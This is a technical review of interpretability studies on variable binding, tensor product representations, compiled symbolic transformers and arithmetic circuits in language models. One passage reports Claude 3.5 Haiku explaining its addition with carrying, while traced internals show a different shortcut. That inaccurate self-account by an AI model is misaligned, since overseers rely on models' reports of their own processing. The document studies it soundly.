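These stories had only two characters, and most earlier studies of binding also used short lists. With 20 names and 20 foods, order tags alone no longer explain what models do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed this with the patching design in which the model has to say what Tim loves, and the donor prompt asks about Ann. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and ran two of the models on eight more. The design distinguishes three routes to an answer:

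- The positional route looks for a group by its place in the list, such as "the second group".
- The lexical route looks for the group that contains the word in the question, such as "Ann".
- The reflexive route uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word, such as "pie".

With two or three groups, the positional route explains the answers well. As the list grows, it remains reliable at the beginning and end but becomes less reliable in the middle. With 20 groups, it correctly predicted only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers for middle positions after patching. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as though the pointer gave only an approximate position.

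The other two routes, lexical and reflexive, are more precise, and word order determines which one the model uses. In "Ann loves ale", the model can store "Ann" at the word "ale", because attention can draw on earlier words. When asked what Ann loves, the model can then find "ale" by the lexical route. But it cannot store "ale" at the word "Ann", which comes first. To answer who loves ale, it therefore needs the reflexive route, in which an earlier step produces a pointer to "Ann".

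To check that the patched vector held a pointer to "pie" and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer in the donor prompt to "cod", a word that did not appear in the receiving prompt. Patching at the layer just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The vector at the earlier layer must therefore have contained a pointer to a word that was missing from the receiving prompt.

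The researchers then built a simple model of how the routes combine. Each group in the list receives a score:

score of group i = positional weight × bell curve centred on the positional route's group + lexical weight (if i is the lexical route's group) + reflexive weight (if i is the reflexive route's group)

The bell curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights and widths to Gemma-2-2B's outputs after patching, then tested the formula on held-out combinations of positions. Its predictions scored about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. An account with only an exact positional route scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50), because it often assigned high probability to the wrong group. Leaving out the reflexive route lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer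 was the first item in its group, and leaving out the lexical route lowered it from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer was the last.

The close fit shows that three signals are enough to predict the effects of this kind of patch, but it does not explain how the heads compute those signals. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) begins to explain this by separating matching by order from matching by word within the queries and keys of attention heads.

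Text length also affects how much each mechanism contributes. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the groups, the formula at first still worked well. But by 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical route had weakened. This may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

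Training also affects how much models rely on position versus content. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared models trained only on text with models also trained on images, using text problems with up to eight objects. The text-only models relied on position, while those also trained on images mostly matched items by content.

A computer does not need such a mixture, because one exact address is enough. The lexical route resembles the way a programming language finds a variable by its name, and the positional route resembles an index into a list. But in a language model, the signals from these routes can strengthen or weaken one another, and if the signal for the correct position is imprecise, the model can retrieve a neighbouring value instead.

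### When a value changes

Variables are useful largely because their values can change, but language models are worse at tracking values that change. *WMIP* (2026) tested 18 models on problems in which a value changes three times. Average accuracy was 53% for the value after the first change and 23 percentage points lower for the value after the third, though the size of the drop is uncertain because several models' responses were often cut off.

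A transformer cannot overwrite a value the way a computer does. Attention only carries information forward, so once the model has processed the word "rabbit", later text cannot alter the vector at that position. The model could either write a new record of the situation after each change, or keep the old bindings and work out the effect of the change when a question requires it.

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested these possibilities with a single swap. The model reads that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then that the items in Boxes R and S are swapped. It must then answer what Box R contains. If the model updates its record as soon as it reads about the swap, it should store the sock with Box R. If it waits until the question, the sock stays linked to Box S, and the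 model answers by looking up Box S's tag.

Patching in Gemma-2-9B supported the second account. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the end of the prompt, whereas information about the boxes came from the sentence describing the swap. Patching the full stop after that sentence had some effect on the answer for the box in question, but patching the end of the prompt had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The model seems to store the instruction to swap and apply it later.

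Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible. They kept a small set of heads active and replaced the output of all the others with an average. The table shows how often the model then ranked the correct object above the other two.

| Model | Heads kept | Full model | These heads only | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
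| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

One group of these heads determines which location the model attends to. When the researchers replaced the heads' attention pattern in Gemma-2-9B with one from a prompt that required the other box, the logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. When the donor prompt contained different objects but required the same box, the logit of the donor's answer rose by only 0.26. The pattern therefore encodes the location rather than the object there.

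The heads in Gemma-2-9B appear to find this location by matching tags. Changing the tag in their queries shifted their strongest attention to the other binding in 47% of prompts, and changing the tags in their keys did so in 31%. Changing both mostly cancelled the effect, with shifts in 12% of prompts compared with 6% for a random change. Swapping both sets of tags had also cancelled the effect in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment. In the Llama models, changing the queries had little effect, and the two changes did not cancel out when combined. Either Llama implements the same strategy differently, or this method only partly captures the form of its tags.

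### Working out the answer when asked

One swap between three boxes is a very simple case. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used seven boxes and longer sequences of instructions to put objects in, remove them or move them. Each prompt ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model had to complete. Most of the results come from CodeLlama-13B, and further tests used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

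The researchers trained two sets of probes at the final word of the prompt. The first set predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the prompt, it was right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. The second set predicted only whether an object was in the box the prompt asked about, and it was right almost 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%. The model evidently had the contents of the queried box available, but not a readable record of all seven boxes. The researchers also could not read a box's updated contents from the instruction that had just changed them.

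Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant instructions in parallel once it knows which box matters. If it had instead applied the changes one by one as it processed the final word, with each layer taking the result of the last, the box's earlier contents should have been easiest to read in earlier layers, and they were not. Researchers have fine-tuned small transformers to update step by step across their layers, but Tang and colleagues suspect that pretrained models don't need to in this task because every instruction names the object it affects.

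A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, since a better probe might find it. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) compared several decoders on stories about people who carry objects between rooms. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations after each sentence identified the objects' locations only 42% of the time. A decoder that carried its own predictions from one sentence to the next, and had a built-in rule that an object moves with whoever holds it, reached 98.1%. A version with the same rule that read each sentence's activations separately reached only 46.2%. Activations after a sentence thus seem to contain good information about what just happened, while the decoder itself did most of the tracking across sentences.

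### How models remove things

The models that Tang and colleagues studied track an object added to a box in much the same way as the box's original contents, using order tags in the same part of the activation space. When an object is removed, the models instead attach a "removed" tag to its name, which makes them less likely to output that name, regardless of which box the object came from. Removed objects reappeared in the models' answers when the researchers erased this tag at the object's name, but not when they erased it at the box number.

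The standard version of the test doesn't reveal this shortcut, because each object occurs only once. The researchers therefore designed three situations in which the shortcut should cause mistakes. The table shows how often the models wrongly left an object out of the box that contained it.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the prompt removes a hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
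| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the prompt removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is slightly unfair, since a reader might assume the writer meant Box 3. Failing in the second is a clear error, because the prompt makes clear which pill is removed. Erasing the tag corrected 73% of CodeLlama's failures and 74% of Llama's in that situation. The larger model rarely failed in the third, so it must have some way to account for the order of instructions.

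The "removed" tag is the least like a variable store of all the mechanisms in this area. A program can delete the contents of one memory location without affecting identical contents elsewhere, but these models tag the value itself, so they partly lose the distinction between a value and its location. The models in these tests had to answer immediately. A model that writes out the contents of each box as it goes can reread what it wrote, and Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because the tags then have to last over shorter stretches of text.

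### Chains of assignments

A variable can also take its value from another variable. In the program "b = 8, q = b, z = q", finding z means following a chain of three assignments. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on such programs. Each program had 16 assignments and a final line naming the variable to evaluate. The chain that determined its value had up to four steps, and other chains served as distractors.

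The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer is a number and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when the network began to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Much later in training, accuracy rose to over 99.9%.

To see how the fully trained network finds the answer, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain and traced where the new number went. It moved through successive layers from "8" in the first assignment to "b" in the second, "q" in the third, and then the question. One attention head handled the second and third steps. The network also stored numbers and variable names in separate parts of the activation space. Replacing only the part for numbers changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases,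 and replacing only the part for names did so in 87%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the network uses its residual stream as addressable memory. Their probes could not read every variable's value from any single vector, so the researchers infer that the network tracks only what it needs for the answer. The order of the text suggests a slightly different interpretation. The question comes last and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the network must have computed the values along the chain before the question named a variable. Unlike the models in the box experiments, it seems to compute at least some values in advance and store each one at its own line.

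The finished network still uses the early shortcut when the answer is on the first line. Its first layers send that number straight to the end of the prompt, and the general mechanism takes over only when the shortcut would fail. This affects how well the network handles new programs. It remained accurate on chains of up to 13 steps as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. The traced mechanism cannot fully explain this, because a 12-layer network cannot follow 13 steps at one step per layer. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell as chains grew longer, and it dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. A computer's variable store, by contrast, lets a program find a value regardless of which line assigned it.

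## Are the internal representations built like symbol structures?

Binding IDs and lookbacks link one value to one variable. A sentence or a sum contains many such links, and a model has to hold all of them in its vectors. McCoy and colleagues propose that it does so with tensor product representations, which team member Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. These encode a whole structure as one vector by multiplying each filler's vector with its role's vector and adding the results.

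### How multiplication preserves order

Suppose a network represents A as 1, B as 2 and C as 3, and represents a pair of letters by adding their numbers. Then CA (3 + 1), AC (1 + 3) and BB (2 + 2) all equal 4.

Now give each position a role vector, (1, 0) for the first letter and (0, 1) for the second. Multiply each letter's number by the vector for its position before adding:

CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = [3, 1]

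AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = [1, 3]

The two pairs now have different vectors, although C still contributes a 3 wherever it stands.

In a real network a filler is usually a vector as well. The tensor product, written ⊗, then multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the subject role is (1, 2), the result is a small table with 2.0 and 4.0 in its first row and −0.3 and −0.6 in its second. Adding the tables for all the pairs gives the table for the whole sentence. The general formula is:

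vector = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and Σ means adding over all the pairs. W and b are the same for every structure. W turns the table into a vector of the right length and may stretch or rotate it, and b shifts it. They are included because two networks can store the same structure in different coordinates, much as heights in metres and feet contain the same information. The transformed numbers no longer look like [3, 1], but they still contain the pattern.

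Reading a filler back is called unbinding. Multiplying [3, 1] by (1, 0) number by number and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, so the first letter is C. When the role vectors are not perpendicular, the vectors used for reading differ from the roles. If the roles are (1, 1) and (0, 1), CA becomes [3, 4]. Multiplying by (1, 0) recovers the 3, and multiplying by (−1, 1) gives −3 + 4 = 1, which is A. Suitable reading vectors exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, unbinding is inexact but can still be accurate. Attention heads multiply the residual stream by learned numbers in this way, so later layers could easily unbind a filler.

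A network could also keep track of order by learning a separate vector for each combination, such as "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object". It would need a vector for every word in every position, and it could not apply what it had learned about cats as subjects to cats as objects. Evidence for symbol structures therefore has to rule out this alternative too.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

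McCoy and colleagues test for tensor product representations with a method called DISCOVER. Their running example is a network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The network's encoder turns the list into a single vector, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone.

The researchers first decide which roles and fillers a list contains. They then fit the formula to the network by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, they feed the formula's vectors into the original decoder and count how often it still produces the entire answer correctly. The decoder has never received these vectors before, so it can succeed only if they contain the necessary information in the form it normally uses.

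For the list Q M Z C, the role of M could be "second from the left", "third from the right", both of these together, "between Q and Z", or "present", which ignores order. When the roles combined both directions, the decoder was right on at least 99.98% of the lists in each of ten copies of the network. Counting from the right worked almost as well, and counting from the left worked poorly, as one might expect in a network that reverses lists. The decoder failed when the only role was "present".

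The formula fits this well even though nothing in the network's design forces its vectors to obey it. If roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the formula requires that the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, equal the vector for V M Z.

The result also held for other small networks. The researchers trained four types, two of them transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. With roles that count from both ends, the decoders' average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the 12 combinations of network and task, and above 99% in the rest. Roles based on neighbouring letters did worse in every case, even though there were 729 of them and only 21 that count from both ends, so the number of adjustable values does not explain the high accuracy.

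The formula without order did fit networks reasonably well when they were trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the input order is irrelevant. Even then, the ordered roles fitted somewhat better in most types of network. These networks seem to rely on structure mainly when their task requires it.

### What a full stop contains

Language models don't compress a text into one vector, so McCoy and colleagues began with the representation at the full stop, the first point where a model has the whole sentence available. They studied seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B, on lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and sentences with more varied grammar.

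To test whether a full stop's vector contains the preceding text, the researchers trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the text from the vector. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right. The transformer correctly reconstructed all of the simple sentences, usually more than 85% of the lists, and usually more than half of the complex sentences. The researchers then gave it vectors from the formula instead.

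For lists, roles based on an item's position from both ends worked about as well as the model's own vectors. For simple sentences, the roles "subject", "verb" and "object" worked perfectly, but this does not show that the models encode grammar, because the subject was always the second word. In the complex sentences, where word order and grammar can be separated, roles based on a word's position worked much better than roles based on grammar.

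This surprised the researchers, since earlier work had found a lot of grammatical information in language models. Their reader had to write the words in order, which might have favoured roles based on word order. So they trained new readers to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence, but the roles based on word order still fitted best. Full stops after plain sentences therefore mostly encode the position of each word, though other tokens may encode more of the grammar.

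The experiment shows that a separately trained network can use the structure, but it doesn't show whether the language model ever does.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

For that reason, the team's largest experiment left out the reader and tested the language model's own answers. It ran GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, on six tasks. The table gives shortened examples.

| Task | Example | Correct answer | Model's accuracy |
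|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 | Above 96% |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. | 76% |
| Running code | Add Q to the front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V | Above 96% |
| Active to passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. | 94% |
| Past to present | The economists stopped the tourists. | The economists stop the tourists. | Above 96% |
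| Statement to question | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? | Above 96% |

McCoy and colleagues kept the vectors for the fixed instructions and replaced all the others in the prompt, at every token and in all 25 layers, with vectors computed from the formula. GPT-OSS then had to write its answer from these replacements. Fitting and testing the formulas took more than 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

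The researchers compared several sets of roles, which differed in two ways. First, the vector at a token might contain only that token, or it might also contain everything before it. In the second case, the vector at "helped" in "The spy helped the poet" would also include "spy", in a role that means roughly "subject noun, as stored at the verb". Second, the roles could be general, recording only a word's place in the line, or specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list assigned to x" for code and "adjective describing the object" for sentences.

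Task-specific roles that covered all the earlier tokens fitted best in all six tasks. GPT-OSS was nearly as accurate with these roles as with its own vectors, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

In five of the six tasks, this set also contained more roles than the next-best set, which might have given it an advantage. But in the syllogism task it had fewer (1,772 against 1,956) and still fitted better. In the three grammar tasks, it fitted only slightly better than roles based on word order, so the fit alone would be weak evidence that GPT-OSS encodes the grammar of these sentences.

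The contrast with full stops bears on whether models process symbols only when a task calls for it. Linear order best described the representations after a plain sentence, while the problem's structure best described them in prompts that set a problem. But one experiment examined a single token through a separate reader, and the other examined every token through the model's own answers. McCoy and colleagues also did not fit the same sentences with and without an instruction, so the task may not explain the difference.

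### Editing one part of a structure

If a vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, researchers should be able to edit what it represents by subtracting one pair and adding another. For example, subtracting "Z in third place" and adding "U in third place" should turn Q M Z into Q M U. Researchers calculate the replacement from the pairs, whereas in patching they copy it from another run of the model.

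McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. On average, the model gave the answer the edit called for in 90.3% of cases. In one arithmetic problem, −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits like this worked 97.8% of the time. In the code task, edits that switched which function the program called worked 95% of the time, and edits that switched which list it used worked 96% of the time.

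Some edits to the internal representations changed the roles of words but not the words. The researchers moved "polite" from the object to the subject in GPT-OSS's representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model answered as though it had read about polite economists. This worked for 98% of adjectives, 89% of phrases such as "near the runner", and 96% of relative clauses, which require changes to many pairs at once.

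Editing the vectors at the word itself was almost enough for most changes of filler, but it worked much less well for changes of role. A word's identity therefore seems to be encoded mainly at the word itself, with information about its role spread over the tokens that follow.

Such edits might still only move words along the line. To check, the researchers used pairs of sentences like these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
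- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth to eighth place, but this moves the adjective to the verb's object in the first sentence and away from the object in the second. If the edits changed only linear order, an edit designed for one sentence should also work on the other. For this kind of pair, matching edits worked in at least 94% of cases and swapped edits almost never did. The difference was less clear with relative clauses, where swapped edits in one condition still worked 39% and 61% of the time, depending on the sentence. GPT-OSS evidently uses grammatical roles in these tasks, along with some linear order.

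The edits satisfy the criterion that changing a representation should change the output as the rule predicts, but they do not rule out a separate vector for each combination of word and role. If a network had learned "cats-as-subject" as a single vector, researchers could subtract that vector and add another just as easily.

### Pairs the formula has never encountered

To rule it out, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting the formula. For example, they might fit it to lists in which C appears only in other positions and other letters appear third. The formula should still predict the right vector for "C in third place" if the network builds it from a general vector for C and a general vector for third place, but not if the network uses a special vector for that pair.

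They compared the results with a generous estimate of how well guessing could do. Suppose a list contains three new pairs, and the formula places all the other letters correctly. Three letters and three empty places remain, and only one of the six ways to match them is right. For n new pairs, the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in n!, the number of possible orders.

A control experiment with two purpose-built networks confirmed that the test works. The first network's encoder was a tensor product representation, while the second's gave each pair its own random vector. The formula fitted both networks on familiar pairs, but on new pairs it succeeded with the first and failed completely with the second. A close fit on familiar material is therefore no evidence of general roles, and this also applies to the main result for GPT-OSS.

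The language models mostly passed. For full stops, the formula predicted new pairs far better than guessing in all seven models, except in some of their first layers. In GPT-OSS, it did so for five of the six tasks. While the researchers were tuning the method on examples with two new pairs, it was 94% accurate for syllogisms and 100% accurate for code and the three grammar tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

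Arithmetic was the exception, at 43%. The edits to arithmetic problems had worked almost perfectly, but they used pairs that the formula had already been fitted to. GPT-OSS may therefore have something closer to a separate vector for "3 as the second number" than a general 3 that it can use in any position. The method might also be at fault, since only ten digits fill the roles in these problems, which leaves little data for fitting the formula. Either way, arithmetic is the best-known example of a symbolic procedure but has the weakest evidence for symbolic representations. A supposed carry variable in Llama's arithmetic also turned out to be doubtful.

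The results for new pairs also depend on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues used to push the formula to use fewer dimensions. The penalty discourages the formula from learning a separate vector for each pair, which a flexible enough formula can do even when the network has general vectors. In trials on three language models with five new pairs, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. That is a large effect for a technical setting, but the penalty alone can't explain the success, because no setting could let the formula predict vectors that follow no pattern.

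The test also used combinations that were new to the formula but not necessarily to GPT-OSS, whose training text contained these words in all sorts of positions. A network can have orderly vectors for combinations from its training and still make errors on new ones, as many networks do.

### What the researchers put in

In this version of DISCOVER, the researchers used their knowledge of arithmetic and Python to write rules that assign each token a role. In arithmetic, a role records whether a number is negative and which operators have come before it. The description of the input therefore already contains part of the analysis that a person would need to solve the problem.

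A successful fit also doesn't show that a network uses every role in the formula. The formula has to contain everything the network relies on, but it can contain more. For example, if a network counts letters only from the left, a formula whose roles give positions from both ends will still fit perfectly, because the positions from the right can go unused. McCoy and colleagues used the same roles for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, although the layers probably differ in what they encode. They accept this because they wanted to know whether any such formula fits, not which is the simplest.

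Several related schemes for encoding structures in vectors are special cases of the same formula, so DISCOVER cannot tell them apart either. They all bind by multiplying and combine by adding, and the evidence supports the claim that the models' internal representations do too.

The larger gap is that DISCOVER describes the vectors a network produces but not the processing that produces them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that GPT-OSS computes tensor products, and they compare their work to a biologist describing the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow. A symbolic procedure also requires steps in the right order, and evidence of that has to come from circuits, such as those for the ABA puzzle.

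### Why "approximate" symbols?

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks contain approximate symbols, as limitivism holds. One of their reasons is that the edits succeeded 90.3% of the time, which is too often for the symbolic structure to be irrelevant but too rarely for GPT-OSS to be using it exactly as a symbol system would.

Their other reason is an odd result in the experiment on full stops. For complex sentences, the reader was more accurate with the formula's vectors than with the model's, although it had trained only on the model's. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 96% with the formula's vectors and 71% with the model's. They interpret this to mean that the model's vectors follow the symbolic pattern with some noise, and that the reader learned to rely on the pattern, which is cleaner in the formula's vectors.

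The second argument is more interesting, but neither is conclusive. An edit can fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted them imperfectly, even if the network's own symbols are exact. A full stop's vector also has other uses, such as predicting how the next sentence begins, so it could contain an exact symbolic structure plus unrelated information that makes the structure harder to read. The formula would then help by leaving that information out. The results fit approximate symbols well, but they would also fit exact symbols stored alongside other information.

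If the symbols are approximate, their deviations from strict symbolic structure may be useful. Most language use is only partly systematic, and a network whose symbols blend into statistical associations might handle it better than a strict symbol system. The GPT-OSS experiment could not test this because a short conventional program could solve all six of its tasks.

McCoy and colleagues also suggest that the brain may use tensor product representations. The formula predicts vectors from language models, and such vectors predict brain responses to sentences fairly well, though the studies used different sentences. Researchers could apply DISCOVER directly to brain recordings, but until they do, there is no direct evidence for the suggestion.

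### A transformer compiled from a symbolic program

DISCOVER describes the vectors of trained networks. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) instead wrote a symbolic program and translated it into the weights of a transformer, so they knew the purpose of every connection.

The main example is a puzzle called Swap. The network is given one solved case, in which "B C V D E" becomes "D E V B C", and has to transform "F G V J K L" in the same way. The answer is "J K L V F G". The letters are arbitrary, and the strings on either side of the V can have any length, so the network first has to work out where each string begins and ends.

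The program is a production system, a list of if-then rules that read from and write to a shared workspace. Several leading theories of human thinking use the same design. In PSL, the team's language for writing production systems, each token has variables that include its symbol, its position and the pattern slot it belongs to. Each rule checks the values of some variables and, if they meet its conditions, sets others.

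For Swap, the rules first analyse the example. One rule marks V as a divider because it occurs in both the example's input and the new input, and the strings on either side of it become slots 1 and 2. Another rule finds each remaining symbol of the example's answer in the example's input and copies its slot label, which shows that the answer consists of slot 2, the divider and slot 1. To write the new answer, the program either continues the current slot, which resembles what an induction head does, or starts the next one. Starting a slot is more abstract because the program must look up which slot comes next in the example's answer and then fetch that slot's content from the new input.

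Two compilers turn these rules into a network. The first rewrites each rule as a query, a key and a value. In the rule that copies slot labels, the query and key contain symbols, so "D" in the answer matches "D" in the input, and the value contains only the slot label. Yang and colleagues describe a similar division in their symbol abstraction heads, which match words but copy only a position. The second compiler turns the queries, keys and values into numerical weights, with one layer of the network for each rule. Each variable has its own block of units, and each value the variable can take has its own unit within that block. The resulting vectors are a simple kind of tensor product representation where each role or filler vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

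Smolensky and colleagues tested the network on four sets of 1,000 problems built from random patterns, and it solved all of them. The table compares it with a small GPT-style transformer that the researchers trained on similar problems.

| Problems | Compiled network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Like those used in training | 100% | 99.97% |
| New symbols | 100% | 0.7% |
| Strings of seven symbols (at most four in training) | 100% | 69% |
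| Patterns with seven slots (at most four in training) | 100% | 22% |

The trained network had learned a method tied to particular symbols, while the compiled one applied its rules to any symbol. The team also showed how to write any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) as a set of PSL rules, which proves that PSL can express every computation a computer can perform.

This answers the old objection that networks cannot, in principle, bind variables and follow rules over them, but it gives no reason to think that language models do so in this way. The researchers say that their work "addresses computability, and not learnability". Their network also differs from an ordinary transformer in ways that help it behave like a symbol system. Each attention head reads from one position instead of averaging over several, and after every layer the network resets each variable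 to a single exact value. When it writes an answer, it passes its whole internal state to the next position, whereas a language model passes on only the token it has chosen, though attention can still read earlier vectors.

Smolensky and colleagues use their design to predict features of trained models, such as attention heads whose queries and keys match on one variable while their values carry another. They suggest testing some of these predictions with DISCOVER. They don't expect a trained model to copy the program rule by rule, because their version needs 29 rules, each with its own layer, and the transformers they trained on the same puzzles had far fewer layers.

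## Do models follow the procedures people describe, or use shortcuts?

Smolensky and colleagues knew which procedure their compiled network followed because they had written it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, learned to add during training, so researchers have had to work out how it adds.

Addition is a useful test because most people can describe the usual method: add the units, carry if necessary, then add the tens. A model that departs from this method might have no general procedure, a different one, or one it applies imperfectly. Someone who forgets to carry a one is still adding, so some mistakes show only that a model doesn't apply a procedure exactly.

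### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this sum with an attribution graph, which diagrams how parts of a network influence one another on a single prompt. They first trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. The replacement is made of units called features, which are easier to interpret than the original neurons. They then worked out which features affect which others, and tested such findings by suppressing or swapping features in the model itself.

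The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature that responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another that represents "the sum is near 92". The other uses only the last digits and leads from "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Haiku's answer.

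Neither path carries a one. Carrying is unnecessary because, if the estimate is off by less than five, only one number fits both the estimate and the last digit. Haiku's method is therefore a shortcut compared with the one taught in school, but it can still be exact. The school method can also rely on memory, since many people have memorized that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got "95", it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for the answer "95" in this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attributed the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions of sums. Neither requires the explanation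 to match the calculation, so a model can learn to describe carrying without using it to find the answer.

Haiku may still be able to carry digits. Its explanation applies the school method correctly, so it can at least write out the steps, and a model that writes out its reasoning before answering might well rely on those steps.

Some of the addition features are also quite general. The feature for "6 plus 9" is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering starts from 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 supply a 9 for the multiplication, and the model answers 27. The same step works regardless of what the numbers represent or how the result is used, as a symbolic procedure requires.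 But each feature covers one pair of digits, like an entry in an addition table.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even for those prompts, its graphs capture only a fraction of what the model does. Haiku may also add in ways the graph doesn't show.

### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), a broader study, found a less orderly process. It tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and two older models on all four basic operations, with problems such as 226 − 68. Patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to produce it.

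The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or when both operands are equal. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they give it the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are largely unrelated and work in no particular order.

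To test this, they disabled the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fitted that type's pattern, and by less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, though, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

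These results are strong evidence that models don't use the school method, at least when they answer immediately. They are weaker evidence that models use no general procedure at all. Llama3-8B's tokenizer encodes each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so the model never receives the separate digits that column addition works on. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that receive each digit as a separate token might behave differently. The researchers also sorted neurons by patterns that people recognise, so an unfamiliar but orderly procedure might look like a set of unrelated rules when examined one neuron at a time.

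### More general mechanisms

Later studies found signs of such a procedure. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that three language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a coil like a spring. Position along the coil represents a number's size, and position around it represents something that repeats, such as the last digit. Feed-forward layers combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. The paper calls this the Clock algorithm because turning a clock's hand also adds. Turning the hour hand forward six hours from eight o'clock gives two o'clock, and the same turn adds six hours from any starting point.

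Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 to 8, the number for August, to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have gone halfway round. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the adding in all the tasks tested. Separate groups of these neurons handle patterns that repeat at different intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. These intervals suit decimal numbers but not months, which repeat every 12. Llama turns a question about months into a general addition problem, which is much closer to applying a rule over variables than to recalling facts about the calendar.

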